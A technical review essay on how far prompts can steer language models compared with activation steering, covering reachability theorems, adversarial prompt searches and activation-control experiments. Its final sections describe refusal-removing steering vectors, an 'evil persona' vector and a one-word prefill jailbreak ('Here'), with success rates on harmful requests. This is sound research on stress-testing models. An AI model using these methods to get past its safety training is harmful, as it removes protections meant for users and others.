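The prompt is the earliest intervention point, and the only one most users have. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem does not cover prompts, because the theorem assumes a free choice of the vector at the final position, while a user can choose only tokens. If the prompt comes before a fixed text, the token at the final position is also fixed, and the prompt can affect that position only through attention.

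With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. Each one produces a single next-token distribution, so prompts of that length reach only finitely many points on the continuous surface that free vectors could cover. Prompts may still be able to meet a less demanding target, such as controlling which token ranks first, since that has only 65,536 possible outcomes.

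### Steering a conversation toward a meaning

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a user can steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". The paper defines a meaning as a set of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, so "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" have the same meaning if the classifier puts them in the same class. It calls a sentence meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text found on the internet. This definition excludes random strings.

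Because a chatbot samples its tokens at random, their reachable set has a probability threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{\,x \in \mathcal{R} : P(x) \geq \theta\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every sentence the model could produce. The model is controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting point from which the model almost certainly produces it within a limited number of steps. A meaning counts as reached if the model produces any sentence with that meaning.

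Soatto and colleagues then model a conversation as a window of recent tokens to which the chatbot and the user take turns adding one token. They prove that the user can control the last $\ell$ tokens in the window only if, with the last $\ell-2$ tokens fixed, changing the earlier ones can produce any next token.

The sufficient condition is much stricter. Changing a single token, with all the others fixed, must be able to produce every possible next token, each from a different choice. Real models are unlikely to meet this condition, because many different words can be followed by a comma. The vocabulary is finite, so if two choices produce the same next token, no choice produces some other token.

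Soatto and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on the postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings in a way that is effectively one-to-one and reaches every meaning. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Nguyen and colleagues, who developed the PID controller, also describe the assumptions as strong. The definition of "well-trained" does little to support the postulate, because it requires only that every sentence with a probability above some $\theta$ be meaningful. If $\theta$ is high enough, a model that spreads its probability thinly over gibberish meets the definition, because none of its sentences has a probability above $\theta$.

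### Prompts of at most k tokens

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, allow meaningless prompts too. They fix a text $x_0$, put a prompt $u$ in front of it, and have the model always choose the most likely next token. The reachable set for prompts of at most $k$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{R}^k_y(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \leq k \text{ makes the model continue } u + x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}$$

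Full controllability would require this set to contain every output for every text, which nobody can check. They therefore define a statistical version, in which a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the targets are unreachable with $k$ tokens. If ten-token prompts can reach 97% of the targets, $\epsilon$ is 0.03.

Their theorem gives a limit on what a prompt can do to the output of a single attention step. At each position of the text, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the prompt and from the text. The text's contribution usually has a component perpendicular to the target, and the prompt has to cancel it. Let $c_i$ be the length of this component at position $i$ when there is no prompt. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

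$$c_i > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

$M_u$ and $M_x$ are the greatest lengths of the input vectors in the prompt and in the text, and $d_{\text{key}}$ is the width of the keys. Each $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the query, key or value matrix can stretch a vector. $g_i$ is the total attention weight on the text and $e^\alpha$ is the most weight that one prompt token can receive, both before the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

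The bound comes from comparing the attention on the prompt with the attention on the text. The prompt receives at most $ke^\alpha/(g_i+ke^\alpha)$ of the total, and its vectors have norm at most $\sigma_v M_u$. The text keeps at least $g_i/(g_i+ke^\alpha)$, so at least that fraction of $c_i$ remains for the prompt to cancel. If the largest possible prompt contribution is smaller than the smallest possible remainder, no prompt of length $k$ can cancel it. Both quantities have the same denominator, which drops out and leaves a bound that grows linearly with $k$.

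For example, suppose $g_i$ is 20, $e^\alpha$ is 2 and $\sigma_v M_u$ is 1. Then $\gamma_i$ is 0.1, and if $c_i$ is 0.5, no prompt of four tokens or fewer can reach the target. A prompt of five tokens might, but the theorem does not promise that it will. (An appendix to the paper suggests that a larger $g_i$ may make targets easier to reach. In fact it lowers the bound, so the theorem rules out more of them.)

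The bound is often too loose to exclude anything. If $\alpha$ is 10, $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000, and the same example gives a $\gamma_i$ of about 1,100. The theorem also cannot rule out any target when the prompt has at least as many tokens as the text, assuming the prompt's vectors can have norms as large as the text's. This assumption is roughly true after normalization, and it implies that $c_i$ cannot exceed $\sigma_v M_u$ and $g_i$ cannot exceed $e^\alpha$ times the number of text tokens.

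The theorem covers only one attention step, not the residual connection, the MLP or the other blocks. Many attention outputs can lead to the same next token, so a token may be reachable even if a particular attention output is not.

### How often a search succeeds

Bhargava and colleagues then searched for prompts that made complete models produce chosen tokens. They tested three models available in 2023 on passages of Wikipedia text, 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test. The table gives the percentage of targets for which they found a prompt of at most ten tokens.

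| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the text | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| A random token from the vocabulary | 46.4 | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the easiest test, because the model often already assigns a high probability to the actual next token. It is also the largest, with 5,000 targets for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row is based on only 25 passages, or 10 for Falcon-40b, each with 75 targets. The third covers 616 targets.

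When the target tokens were chosen at random, some that the model had ranked as least likely became its top prediction after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search could reach, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to how long the prompt had to be.

For prompts of up to three tokens, the search worked backward. It tried every token in the vocabulary directly before the text, kept the one that made the target most likely, and then repeated this in front of the chosen token. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, it used greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. This search started from random tokens. In each of 34 rounds, it used the gradient at the embeddings to pick 128 promising replacements for each position, tested 768 random swaps drawn from them, and kept the best.

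The success rates are lower bounds on what prompts can reach because, as with steering vectors, a failed search does not prove that no prompt would work. For each target, the whole procedure tests at most about 300,000 of the $10^{48}$ possible prompts.

The search can miss a working prompt even when that prompt is only one token long. It keeps the token that gives the target the highest probability, but the target may not be the most likely output after that token. Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of 0.3 and another output 0.4, while a second prompt gives the target 0.2 and every other output less. Only the second prompt makes the target the most likely output, but the search discards it.

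We do not know how many of the 54% of random targets that Bhargava and colleagues' search missed are unreachable. The final layer's limits are probably not the main reason for the misses, since tokens that can never rank first seem to be rare in language models. Jiang and Haghtalab's search at GPT-2's embeddings never failed, perhaps because free vectors are easier to optimize than tokens. But their search could also set a vector for every output token, whereas Bhargava and colleagues could not change the text that followed the prompt.

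### Dialogue as a control process

A user who gets the wrong answer can reply and try again. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) treats this exchange as a control process. The starting prompt is the initial state, each user message is an input $u_t$, and each reply is the next state $x_t$. A function $h$ turns the reply into a measurement $y_t = h(x_t)$, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1.

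The reachable set contains every measurement that some sequence of messages can produce by turn $t$ from a given start. Since prompts are discrete, this set may consist of scattered points even when the score is continuous. The range of scores is therefore divided into $N$ bins to check which ones the model reaches.

Their method draws random messages from a distribution chosen in advance and records the results. If a bin has a probability of at least $p$, then $m$ independent samples all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. To keep the chance of missing any such bin below $\delta$, it is enough to take

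$$m \geq \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, the guarantee requires 104 samples. It requires no information about the model's layers or weights. In 200 repetitions of the procedure on one model, 104 samples achieved the guaranteed confidence, and about 40 would have been enough.

The guarantee covers only the messages sampled. The estimate can easily miss a bin that only one clever prompt in a million would reach. Bhargava and colleagues searched for such prompts, while Cheng and colleagues measured what ordinary requests achieve.

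The test for controllability repeats the reachability procedure from many starting prompts and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. It is meant to find the values reachable from at least 90% of possible starts. The paper proves a limit on how many values this method wrongly includes, but a footnote mistakenly says that it never wrongly excludes one. With 57 sampled starts, a value reachable from 95% of all starts is kept only about 5% of the time, because a single failure removes it. The estimate is therefore stricter than the definition, and a model judged not fully controllable may have failed from only a few starts.

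### Asking for a chosen level of formality

In one task, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write a story with a given percentage of formality. After each miss, the user gave the model the requested and measured scores and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. The starting prompts were unrelated conversation openings.

With the instruction alone, none of the three models could cover the whole range within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. When the first message also included five examples at different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09, while choosing levels at random would give an average error of about 0.33.

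Feedback sometimes worked as intended. When the target was 25.65%, Qwen3-4B first wrote a complaint about the weather, which scored 12.27%, and then one about the rain, which scored 25.24%. But when the target was 96.31%, it scored 99.72% and then stayed above 99.6% for three more tries, changing only the last words of a sentence about proceeding to a location. The models often overshot even though the feedback included how far off they were.

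A model has full coverage if each level appears in response to some message, even if that message didn't ask for that level. A model can therefore have full coverage without following requests. For example, two image generators produced images across the whole range of color saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so a user could hardly control the saturation.

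On other tasks, a model's success was hard to predict from its results on formality. When Cheng and colleagues gave models five examples and asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. For strings of one to ten characters, the best coverage was 80%. Qwen3-4B was perfect when asked for an even or an odd number, but Gemma3-4B failed to cover both options. Image generators also struggled to place an object in a given part of the picture.

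Coverage of the formality range rose with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though without examples even the largest was off by about 0.25 on average. These models are small by current standards, so the results may be a poor guide to the best systems of 2026. The results do show that a model can fail to reach a simple target through plain requests even though some other prompt would work. For formality, Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that prompts exist for the requested levels.

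### Changing internal states by instruction

A prompt can also target a model's activations instead of its output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test of this in which Claude models were told to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The direction representing the word became stronger in some layers. When the models were told not to think about the word, the direction was weaker, but still above its normal level.

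*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model had to copy one of 50 sentences exactly while following an instruction about one of ten concepts, such as bread. The researchers computed a direction for each concept by taking the model's state after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average state for unrelated words. They measured the concept's strength as the component of the residual stream along that direction.

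The table shows six of the models. The third column gives the rank correlation between the requested intensity, from 1 to 4, and the measured strength of the concept. All other columns give the effect in standard deviations, calculated from the concept's strength across sentences without an instruction.

| Model | Rise when told to think about the concept | Drop below normal when told not to | Order of four intensities | Concentration at the requested layer |
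|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 11.28 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.007 |

An instruction could strengthen the concept in every model, but by very different amounts. The instruction "do not think about bread" also mentions bread, yet it left the concept's strength near its normal level in most models, so mentioning the concept does not by itself explain the increase. Model size did not predict control well. On an overall score combining six measures, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first and the two GPT-OSS models ranked last.

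The return to normal may be less complete than it looks. After an instruction not to think about a concept, the residual stream in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B still pointed more toward that concept than usual. Its component along the concept's direction was nearly normal only because the stream had also become shorter. Normalization undoes that shortening, so later blocks would still receive more of the concept than usual.

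Control was strongest in the deeper half of the network. In 19 of the 25 models, the rise peaked at 85 to 100% of the depth. But when Kowalski and colleagues asked the models to think about a concept only at a particular layer, none could. The highest score for concentration at the requested layer was 0.054, and they had defined full control as a score of 5.

A transformer would find it hard to follow an instruction to represent a concept only at layer 20, because block 20 would have to write the concept into the residual stream and block 21 would have to erase it. Ordinary training also gives a model no obvious reason to learn which of its layers is number 20. A researcher can choose the exact layer at which to add a steering vector, but when a user writes an instruction, the model's weights determine which layers it affects.

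Position was easier to control than depth. Telling the models to think about the concept only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence had some effect, most reliably at the end. But the models did not start or stop at precise points, and they could not restrict the concept to punctuation or adjectives.

### Changes that nobody names

In these tests, the instruction names the concept. Moving the activations along a direction that the prompt does not describe is harder. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could do this to a limited extent. The researchers showed a model sentences labeled by its own activations along some direction, then asked it to produce activations matching a given label.

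Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, point out that in the version of the task where the model writes a new sentence, it can succeed by imitating the examples. If the sentences with one label are all about kindness, another sentence about kindness will probably move the activations in the right direction. To rule this out, they made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received only a score, which a probe for sentiment, morality or truth computed from its activations.

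Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters showed no reliable control over their activations. The sentiment probe's readings at the middle layer rose over the conversation whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or was random. A longer conversation evidently changes the activations by itself, so a rise alone is not evidence of control.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 42 activation measurements, most of them chosen to have no obvious connection to the text. When models could write their own sentences, the best one moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts when it wrote sentences for them, so the choice of text could account for the effect.

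With the sentence fixed, seven of the ten models showed no control. In Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, asking for a higher score instead of a lower one changed the score by up to 2 points. Explaining how the score was computed rarely helped.

These experiments test whether a model can use a score to find the right change, which is a stricter test than whether some prompt could cause that change. Baldelli and colleagues did not search for prompts that would move each measurement, whereas Bhargava and colleagues did run such a search for output tokens. A similar search for the measurements might reach directions that no instruction describes, including some that the models could not find themselves.

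## Internal states that steering reaches and prompts do not

A researcher can add any vector to a model's residual stream, while a user can only produce states that some prompt leads to. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always takes a model to a state that no prompt can produce. They conclude that successful steering is no evidence that a user could get the same behavior by prompting. Their proof only rules out exact matches, so its relevance to behavior depends on how close a prompted state must be to the steered state to produce the same behavior.

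### Different prompts give different states

The argument builds on a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). With probability one over the random choice of a model's initial weights, the function from prompts to final states at the last token is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same state.

For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

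$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

If the MLPs use a smooth activation such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off every block and giving those tokens different embeddings separates them. If they differ only earlier, setting an attention head to copy the token from the first position where they differ separates them.

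Random initialization then has zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that this remains true after a finite number of gradient descent steps, because a step cannot map a region of parameter space with volume to one without volume.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and to optimizers such as Adam. The proof does not cover clipped gradients or low-precision training, both of which are common in large models. For those models the evidence comes from tests. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no two alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end.

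If every prompt has its own state, one can recover the prompt from the states. The SIPIT algorithm does this using the states at all positions of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

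### Why a steered state matches no prompt

With the text held fixed, steering at a layer adds $\lambda v$ to the state there and changes nothing else in that layer. The steered state at position $i$ matches position $k$ of another prompt only if

$$r_i + \lambda v = r'_k$$

A model with a finite vocabulary and context window has finitely many prompts. The states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between them "holes". They prove that, for three ways of choosing the steering vector, steering almost surely lands in a hole.

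If $v$ is drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the probability that $r_i + \lambda v$ equals any of finitely many points is zero. This argument requires only that the number of prompts is finite, so it holds even without injectivity.

**Difference-of-means vectors** depend on the same weights as the states that prompts produce, so it is harder to rule out that a steered state matches one of them. Mishra and colleagues again treat the distance between the two states as a real-analytic function of the weights and construct weights for which it is not zero. They require at least two prompts in each half of the contrast set, because a match is easy to produce with only one. For example, subtracting the state for "Hate" from the state for "Love" and adding the result at strength 1 to the run on "Hate" gives exactly the state for "Love".

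The proof also assumes that within each half of the contrast set, no position holds the same token in every prompt. The paper claims that all practical contrast sets meet this condition, but chat prompts don't, because they all start with the same marker. The construction appears to need only a weaker condition, so the conclusion probably still holds.

**Vectors chosen to force a match.** A researcher can always pick $v^* = r'_k - r_i$ and make the states equal at one position. For the same vector to work at the next position, the two prompts' states would have to differ there by the same amount. Suppose the states are single numbers, 2 and 5 for the steered prompt and 3 and 9 for the other. Adding 1 turns the 2 into 3, but it turns the 5 into 6 instead of 9. Mishra and colleagues prove that with a constant vector, the match almost surely fails at the next position. Patching can copy a different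 vector into each position and so reproduce another prompt's states at all of them.

### How little an exact mismatch implies

Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the residual stream activation would also move the model into an internal state that no prompt reaches, but nobody would expect it to produce a behavior that prompts cannot.

The map from prompts to internal states is injective, so "Keep it short" and "Please be brief" never produce the same state. Both can still make a model answer briefly, which shows that a prompt can reproduce a behavior without reproducing the state that first caused it. Mishra and colleagues write in a figure caption that no real prompt exhibits the steered behavior, but their theorems don't prove this.

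A prompt does not need to match the steered state exactly to produce the same text. The logits change continuously with the state, so if one token leads the others by some margin, it also ranks first for all sufficiently similar states, and it may for distant ones too. At each step of the reply, the prompt only has to produce a state in the large region where the right token ranks first, and the finite number of prompts does not rule that out.

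Even the exact claim needs qualification on real hardware, because computers store activations with limited precision. A state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits when stored at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000. There are therefore more 4,000-token prompts than possible states, and some of these prompts must share a state. This does not show that any prompt produces a particular steered state, but a proof based on sets of zero volume no longer rules it out.

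Such collisions seem to be rare among ordinary prompts. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, and a few when they were rounded to 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues say their theorems do not cover rounding, but their experiments gave similar results on a version of Llama with 4-bit weights.

The finite number of prompts also explains why these results are compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem that every output has some input, since the theorem is about continuous inputs. For example, $2x$ can equal 3 if $x$ can be any real number, but not if $x$ must be a whole number. Similarly, some vectors at the embedding lead to the steered state, but at least one of them almost surely does not belong to a token in the vocabulary.

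### Searching for a prompt that imitates steering

Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that removes refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. They also made preliminary attempts with other search methods, including one on Llama-3.1-8B.

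| Attempt | Match with the steered states | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT, trying every token at each position | None; the nearest tokens were usually those of the original prompt | Ordinary, unsteered reply |
| 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant replies | Worse than with no examples | Fewer refusals with 32 or 64 examples |
| Instruction to copy the steered reply | None | Identical to the steered reply |
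| Automatic prompt optimization | None | Refusal, in the printed example |
| Up to 15 trained soft-prompt vectors | Not reported | Did not reproduce the steered reply |

SIPIT tests for an exact match among prompts of the same length as the original. It recovered the prompts from unsteered states, where the distance for the right token was almost zero, but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. The remaining distance was large, but it mostly reflects the vector $\lambda v$ that the researchers added. When the nearest token is the original one, the distance from the steered state to the nearest natural state is the length of $\lambda v$.

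The nearest tokens were usually the original ones, even at high steering strengths, so the steered states were not approaching those of another prompt of the same length. Since the original prompt gives an ordinary reply, the nearest state the search found did not produce the steered behavior.

The test with examples uses longer prompts and measures how close the resulting states come to the steered ones. In Llama, the distance grew with the number of examples, while in the other two models it stayed fairly flat. But dozens of examples change a state in many ways, and the distance includes all of those changes, whether or not they affect the reply.

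In the same test, Mishra and colleagues also measured behavior, though crudely, by counting a reply as compliant if it lacked stock refusal phrases. With 64 examples, Llama answered a request for a hacking program by describing "a social media program to promote a secure network". This reply contains no such phrase, but it is not the program requested. The fall in refusals therefore overstates how closely the examples imitated steering.

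The copying test is the clearest evidence that different states can produce the same text. It provides little evidence about whether a user who didn't already have the reply could obtain it, because the prompt contained the whole reply.

The failure with soft prompts suggests that some of the searches were weak. Mishra and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to soft prompts, because there are infinitely many of them, yet the search still failed. Searches over real tokens may also have failed because they were weak, so none of these experiments shows that no prompt produces the steered behavior.

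### How similar the effects of prompting and steering are

Changing a prompt often shifts the model's states in roughly the way a steering vector does. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models the same texts with two different questions, such as what a story is about and what emotion it expresses. They did the same with images, using three models that accept image input. They then looked for a single function that turns the states under one question into the states under the other.

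A constant shift explained the largest share of the difference on new examples. Rotating, rescaling and mixing the coordinates explained smaller additional shares. A further experiment tested whether these functions captured what matters for behavior. While the model ran on the first question, the final token's state at one layer was replaced with the transformed state, and the output was checked to see whether it answered the second question.

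The constant shift changed the answers substantially, but more flexible functions brought them closer to those from the real second prompt. Small remaining differences between states can therefore affect behavior. Distance from the target state is not enough to predict behavior, because a state may be near the target but lack something the later blocks use, or be far from it in ways that do not affect their output.

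In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's internal states as the model writes. They took a reply written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran it through the model with and without that instruction. The difference between the two states at each token is the instruction's effect. They also separated the effect accumulated up to a layer from what that layer itself adds by attending to the instruction.

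They did this for three traits in three models. In eight of the nine cases, the last layer that contributed strongly was either the best layer for single-layer steering or the one just before it. The accumulated effect began to level off around the same depth. A plausible explanation is that steering works best once the model has extracted most of the information it uses from an instruction, because one vector can then replace the contributions of all the earlier layers.

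Eight out of nine is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the profiles were nearly the same for all three traits within a model, which leaves closer to three independent cases. The paper attributes the best layers to earlier work on persona vectors, but that work did not test Llama-3.2-3B. Heyman and Vandeputte set the steering layer for that model themselves. The comparison also accepts either of two neighboring layers.

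An instruction's effect varied greatly from token to token. It was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn toward or away from the trait, and almost absent elsewhere. A constant vector cannot reproduce this, so Heyman and Vandeputte trained a version whose strength depends on the state:

$$h \to h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it at each token, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. In one variant they trained these values at every layer to bring the steered states close to the prompted ones. They measured the remaining error as

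$$E = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steer}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert}$$

where each $\Delta$ is a change from the unsteered state. Without steering, $E$ is 1. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, methods that steered at one layer had an error above 1 at that layer, so they left the model farther from the prompted state than no steering would have. The error fell below 1 in later layers. A steered state can thus be far from anything a prompt produces where the researcher intervenes and still have effects that resemble prompting further downstream.

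The version trained at every layer came much closer to the prompted states. From layer 10 onward, its states were nearer to them than the states produced by paraphrases of the same instruction were to each other. Since two prompts with the same purpose can produce states that far apart, a steered state is not unnatural just because it differs somewhat from a prompted one.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering to imitate prompts. Success at this shows that steering can reach states close to some prompted ones, but it does not show that every steering vector has a prompt that produces a nearby state. Mishra and colleagues started from steering vectors and looked for prompts, which is what a user would have to do to reproduce a given steering effect with a prompt.

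### Replacing one prompt token with one steering vector

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give conditions under which steering an existing token and adding a token to the prompt have exactly the same effect on an attention head. Suppose that in the head's weighted average, the last token of the text has weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, both before the weights are scaled to sum to 1, and an added prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. The steered token can replace both if its new weight and value are

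$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, if the text token has weight 1 and value 4 and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 8, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 7. It then contributes $4 \times 7 = 28$ to the weighted sum, the same as $1 \times 4 + 3 \times 8$.

The vector that achieves this is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

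where $h_t$ and $h_p$ are the states of the text token and the prompt token. The first part sets the value. The direction $z$ is one that the head's value matrix ignores, so the coefficient $c$ can adjust the attention weight without changing the value. The construction works whenever some such direction affects the weight.

This result is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' theorems. The steered token's own state can be one that no prompt produces, but a later token that attends to it through this head receives exactly what an extra word in the prompt would have supplied.

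But the equivalence covers only one head at one layer, with all the original states held fixed, and the proof leaves out normalization and positional encoding. A real layer has many heads, and the same vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where each head has a suitable vector but no single vector works for both. Longer prompts are also harder to replace, because each extra token can further restrict the later tokens for which the match holds. In OLMo 3 7B, with its full attention computation, errors generally grew as the researchers added prompt tokens or steered more positions.

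Because of this equivalence, they tested Prefix Steering, which steers the final prompt token and at most a few generated tokens, then stops. Like a prompt, it acts early and leaves the rest of the reply to the unmodified model. They tested it on safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a math problem, using four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, with less damage to other abilities. It even affected the format of answers that came after long reasoning.

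Little of a steered change carries over to the same layer at the next token, but the change can still affect later tokens through attention at higher layers and through the words already generated. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then continued to refuse. Zhu and Zhu did not determine how much of the lasting effect comes from the words and how much from the altered activations. If most of it comes from the words, anyone who can put the same words into the reply could get a similar result without steering.

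Ordinary prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on writing the answer as plain text. Each prompt was only a short instruction, so these results do not show the best that prompting could achieve.

### What steering shows about users who can only type

If steering produces a behavior, the blocks after the intervention point can produce it from at least one state. Steering can also show what a model knows. If one fixed vector stops a model from refusing, and the model then gives correct, specific answers to many unrelated requests, the details must come from the model, because one vector could not contain them all.

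To test whether a user could obtain those answers, Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-only attack that forced the model's reply to begin with the word "Here". The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that the models did not refuse, again judged by the absence of stock refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
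| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

In the first four models, a single word had much of the effect of steering, although the internal states were different. A model can therefore be vulnerable to a prompt with the same effect as steering even if no prompt produces the same internal state. The single-word attack requires control over the start of the model's reply, which some programming interfaces allow but ordinary chat windows usually do not.

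The last model had received latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to harmful changes in its activations so that it learns to resist them. It completely withstood the one-word attack but did not withstand steering. So steering can succeed where a particular text attack fails, though another prompt might still work.

Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to steering separately, and their results support this. A high success rate for steering matters directly when attackers can download the weights. If users can reach the model only through text, the rate indicates what behavior a prompt might produce, and testers have to search for such prompts directly.
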